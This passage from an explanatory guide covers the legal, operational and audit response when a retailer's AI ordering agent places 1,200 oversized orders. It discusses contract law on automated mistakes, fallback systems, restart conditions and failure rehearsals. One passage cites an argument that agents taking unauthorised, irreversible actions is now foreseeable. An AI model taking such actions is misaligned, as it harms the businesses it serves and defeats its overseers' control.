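The supplier might refuse to cancel anything and demand payment for all 1,200 orders. Whether it is entitled to that payment depends on the country and the contract, but the usual starting point favours the supplier.

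Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets automated systems form contracts without human review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably make binding purchases this way. In England, *Artificial acceptance*, by the law firm Cripps, describes an AI system as an instrument of its user, who must honour the terms it accepts. *Agentic AI*, by the law firm Mallesons, advises companies in Australia to assume that they are liable for what their agents do, though the firm knew of no Australian case on this.

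The rules for human agents don't fully apply to AI agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that under US law, a human agent who overspends by $50 without authority may have to pay the $50. Software has no money and no legal identity, so the deployer or the supplier bears the loss. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own wrong advice about a discounted fare. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

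The retailer's best argument is that the supplier knew the orders were a mistake. In England, one party's mistake typically does not void a contract unless the other party knew of it, according to Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*. In the classic example, *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), the sellers quoted a price for hare skins by the pound when they meant by the piece, a confusion over units much like the pack fault. The court found that the buyer could not reasonably have believed the sellers meant to offer that price.

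Knowledge of a mistake is harder to prove when computers trade with each other. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a fault led a cryptocurrency platform to buy on its customers' behalf at prices far above the market. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) let the trades stand. Nobody knew about each trade as it happened, so the judges considered what the programmer of the seller's software had known up to the time of the contracts. They found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake.

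The customers' mistake was also about how the platform would work, not the terms of the trades. The retailer could argue that its own mistake was about a term, the quantity. But the ruling dealt only with deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so it is uncertain how a court would apply the ruling to an AI model.

The UN's trade law commission has drafted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2024) for countries to adopt. Under it, a company cannot disown an automated action solely because the result was unexpected. An optional article makes an exception if the company could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. Otherwise, according to UNCITRAL's guide, the company bears the risk of its system's output.

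Where a country has enacted that exception, the retailer's argument would be stronger for later orders than for the first. A supplier could assume that one large order was for a promotion, but 1,200 orders at 12 times the usual quantity should prompt a phone call. The retailer must also show that it could not have expected the fault, which becomes harder as incidents accumulate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that published incidents already make unauthorised, irreversible actions by agents foreseeable. That argument concerns negligence, but a supplier could make a similar one about a contract.

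Revoking the agent's authority does not cancel the contracts it has already made. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, ending a human agent's authority generally affects only later acts. A supplier who hasn't heard that the authority has ended may be able to hold the company to those later acts too, based on the agent's apparent authority (the impression of authority that the company has created). A court might reason similarly about software, so the retailer should promptly tell its suppliers that it has stopped the agent.

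A company may also be held responsible for agents it leaves running. In July 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California found that the defendants in *Capconvert v. Brown* had violated a court order by continuing to operate AI agents connected with a former employer's information, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026).

None of these cases involved an AI agent that ordered too much stock, and neither did *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an August 2026 appeal over a shopping assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes that dispute as one about access to Amazon's computers. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in July that existing law can largely deal with harm from AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI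 harms* (2026), but that general conclusion doesn't settle who pays for the retailer's shampoo.

A contract can let a company escape the unexpected results of an automated transaction. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms that the European Law Institute has not yet approved. In one version, a company can escape an "unexpected outcome" only if it gives prompt notice. The parties can define such outcomes by setting limits in the contract. The retailer could propose that any order above three times the usual quantity counts as one. The notice period should start when the retailer discovers the fault, because a deadline of 24 hours after each order would have protected only the last day's orders. In return, a supplier would probably want payment for wasted packing.

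### Keeping the shops supplied

Meanwhile, the shops need about 20,000 order lines a day. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend designing agents that can still do part of their work when some functions fail. The retailer has three ways to continue ordering.

| Fallback | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rule-based system | Orders a set quantity when stock falls below a set level | It handles promotions and new products badly |
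| Reduced agent | Orders from the 299 unaffected suppliers, under lower caps | It is unsafe until engineers know how far the fault extends |
| Buyers | Place orders by hand | All 20,000 lines would take about 125 people |

It usually makes sense to combine software with manual work. If the old system can handle 17,000 product lines, buyers need about 150 hours a day for the rest, the work of 19 people. With fewer buyers, the retailer would start with food and medicines and leave slow-selling goods for later. If engineers confirm that the fault affects only one supplier, the reduced agent can handle nearly all the lines, and buyers need only 20 hours a day for that supplier's 400.

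Any fallback needs an accurate record of goods on the way. If a buyer cancels an order but the record still shows 144 bottles coming, the old system won't reorder and the shop will run out.

A fallback also becomes less reliable when nobody uses it. If 2% of products change supplier, price or pack size each month and nobody updates the old system, more than a fifth of its entries will be wrong after a year. Its passwords may have expired, and the people who understood it may have left. The retailer could prevent this by having the old system place 1,000 real order lines a day, which would also let it compare the old system with the agent.

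This matters even if the agent never fails, because the provider may withdraw the underlying model. Mallesons notes that providers retire some leading models after only about one to two years. Retirement usually comes with notice, but a forced shutdown might not. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes several US bills, including one that would make developers throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage.

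If the provider cuts off the model, the reduced agent stops too, along with any AI reviewer that uses the same model. The retailer could keep another provider's model running in shadow as a possible replacement. At one cent a line, this would cost $200 a day. The rule-based system remains the safest fallback because it doesn't need a model.

### Conditions for restoring access

The six agencies recommend investigating security incidents with Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method that looks for causes across the whole system, not just in the part that failed. An investigator of the pack fault might find that the agent misread the catalogue, that the quantity cap compared packs with bottles, and that the alarm went to an inbox nobody read at the weekend. Correcting only the agent would leave the other two problems in place.

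The retailer should restore the agent's access only when it has met five conditions:

1. Engineers have found the cause and can reproduce the fault.
2. The fault no longer gets through when they replay it against the repair.
3. The owner has revised the limits that failed.
4. The agent restarts at a lower stage of authority, such as shadow running or approval of every order.
5. A named person has signed and dated the decision.

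Engineers can replay the inputs from all 1,200 faulty orders through the repaired agent without sending anything to the supplier. If the agent makes no errors, its error rate on such orders is probably below 0.25%, by the 3/n rule. But these orders all went to one supplier, so the test should also include orders to other suppliers that sell in packs. Engineers should also send the original faulty orders straight to the enforcement point, to check that the new cap stops them without relying on the agent.

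If nobody can find the cause, the agent should stay in shadow running.

The head of purchasing should sign off on the restart after someone other than the engineer who made the repair has checked the replay. There will be pressure to restart early. If buyers are placing 3,000 lines a day at an extra $2.30 each, restarting a day early saves $6,900. But another full day of the same fault would cost the retailer $264,000 if it couldn't cancel any of the orders, so restarting early is worthwhile only if the chance of a repeat is below about 3%.

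### Rehearsing a failure

The six agencies advise organisations to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from the compromise of an agent. The retailer can do this by inventing a shop and a supplier, with orders to the supplier going to a test inbox. The agent places ordinary orders for the shop for a few weeks, so that monitoring has a normal pattern to compare against. The organiser then exempts the invented supplier from the quantity cap and the automatic pause, and raises the invented shop's sales figures so that the agent orders 12 times too much. A few managers know about the rehearsal, but the duty engineer doesn't.

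| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event | Excess orders in a real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:07 p.m. | The first wrong order arrives | – | – |
| 2:48 p.m. | The alarm rings | 41 to detect | $18,800 |
| 3:10 p.m. | The engineer stops the agent | 22 to decide | $10,100 |
| 3:41 p.m. | The last wrong order arrives | 31 to cut off | $14,200 |

In this example, the retailer would save more by holding queued orders than by making the engineer decide faster. The organiser should watch the test inbox until the next day, because a scheduled job could place another order. Buyers should then use the repair key to cancel the test orders, and the fallback should place the invented shop's next order.

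Recovery can fail in circumstances that a simple rehearsal doesn't cover. Waghmare and Sufi tested a documented method for reversing a saved change in Git, a system that tracks versions of software. The method did not fully restore the earlier state if the user had been in the middle of merging two versions. The retailer should therefore rehearse with some orders already packed and others awaiting a reply. It should also rehearse at different times, since a rehearsal on a Tuesday afternoon shows little about how recovery would go on a Saturday night. Two rehearsals a year, with another after any major change, would be a reasonable start.

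### Evidence for an auditor

A written policy shows what the retailer intended to do. An auditor should ask for records of the controls working and choose which ones to examine, because the retailer may otherwise show only its best cases.

| Evidence | What the auditor should check |
|---|---|
| Decision register | Each decision has a current owner, and its estimates have sources and review dates |
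| Credentials | Every key belongs to one agent, and a revoked key fails when someone tries it |
| Limits | The enforcement point refuses a planted oversized order |
| Approvals | Reviewers catch planted errors, and their response times are plausible |
| Logs | The agent cannot edit them, and they match suppliers' confirmations |
| Changes of authority | Each increase has evidence for the current version and a signature |
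| Rehearsals | The timings run to the last order received, and someone has fixed the problems found |
| Fallback | It has recently placed real orders, and its pack sizes are correct |
| Supplier contracts | They state cancellation periods and who bears the cost of an agent's mistakes |
| Past incidents | The file contains the cause, the replay results, the revised limits and the decision to restart |

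The auditor can also pick a delivered order at random and ask the retailer to trace it back through the supplier's confirmation, the rule that allowed the order and the data the agent used, to the person responsible for the agent.
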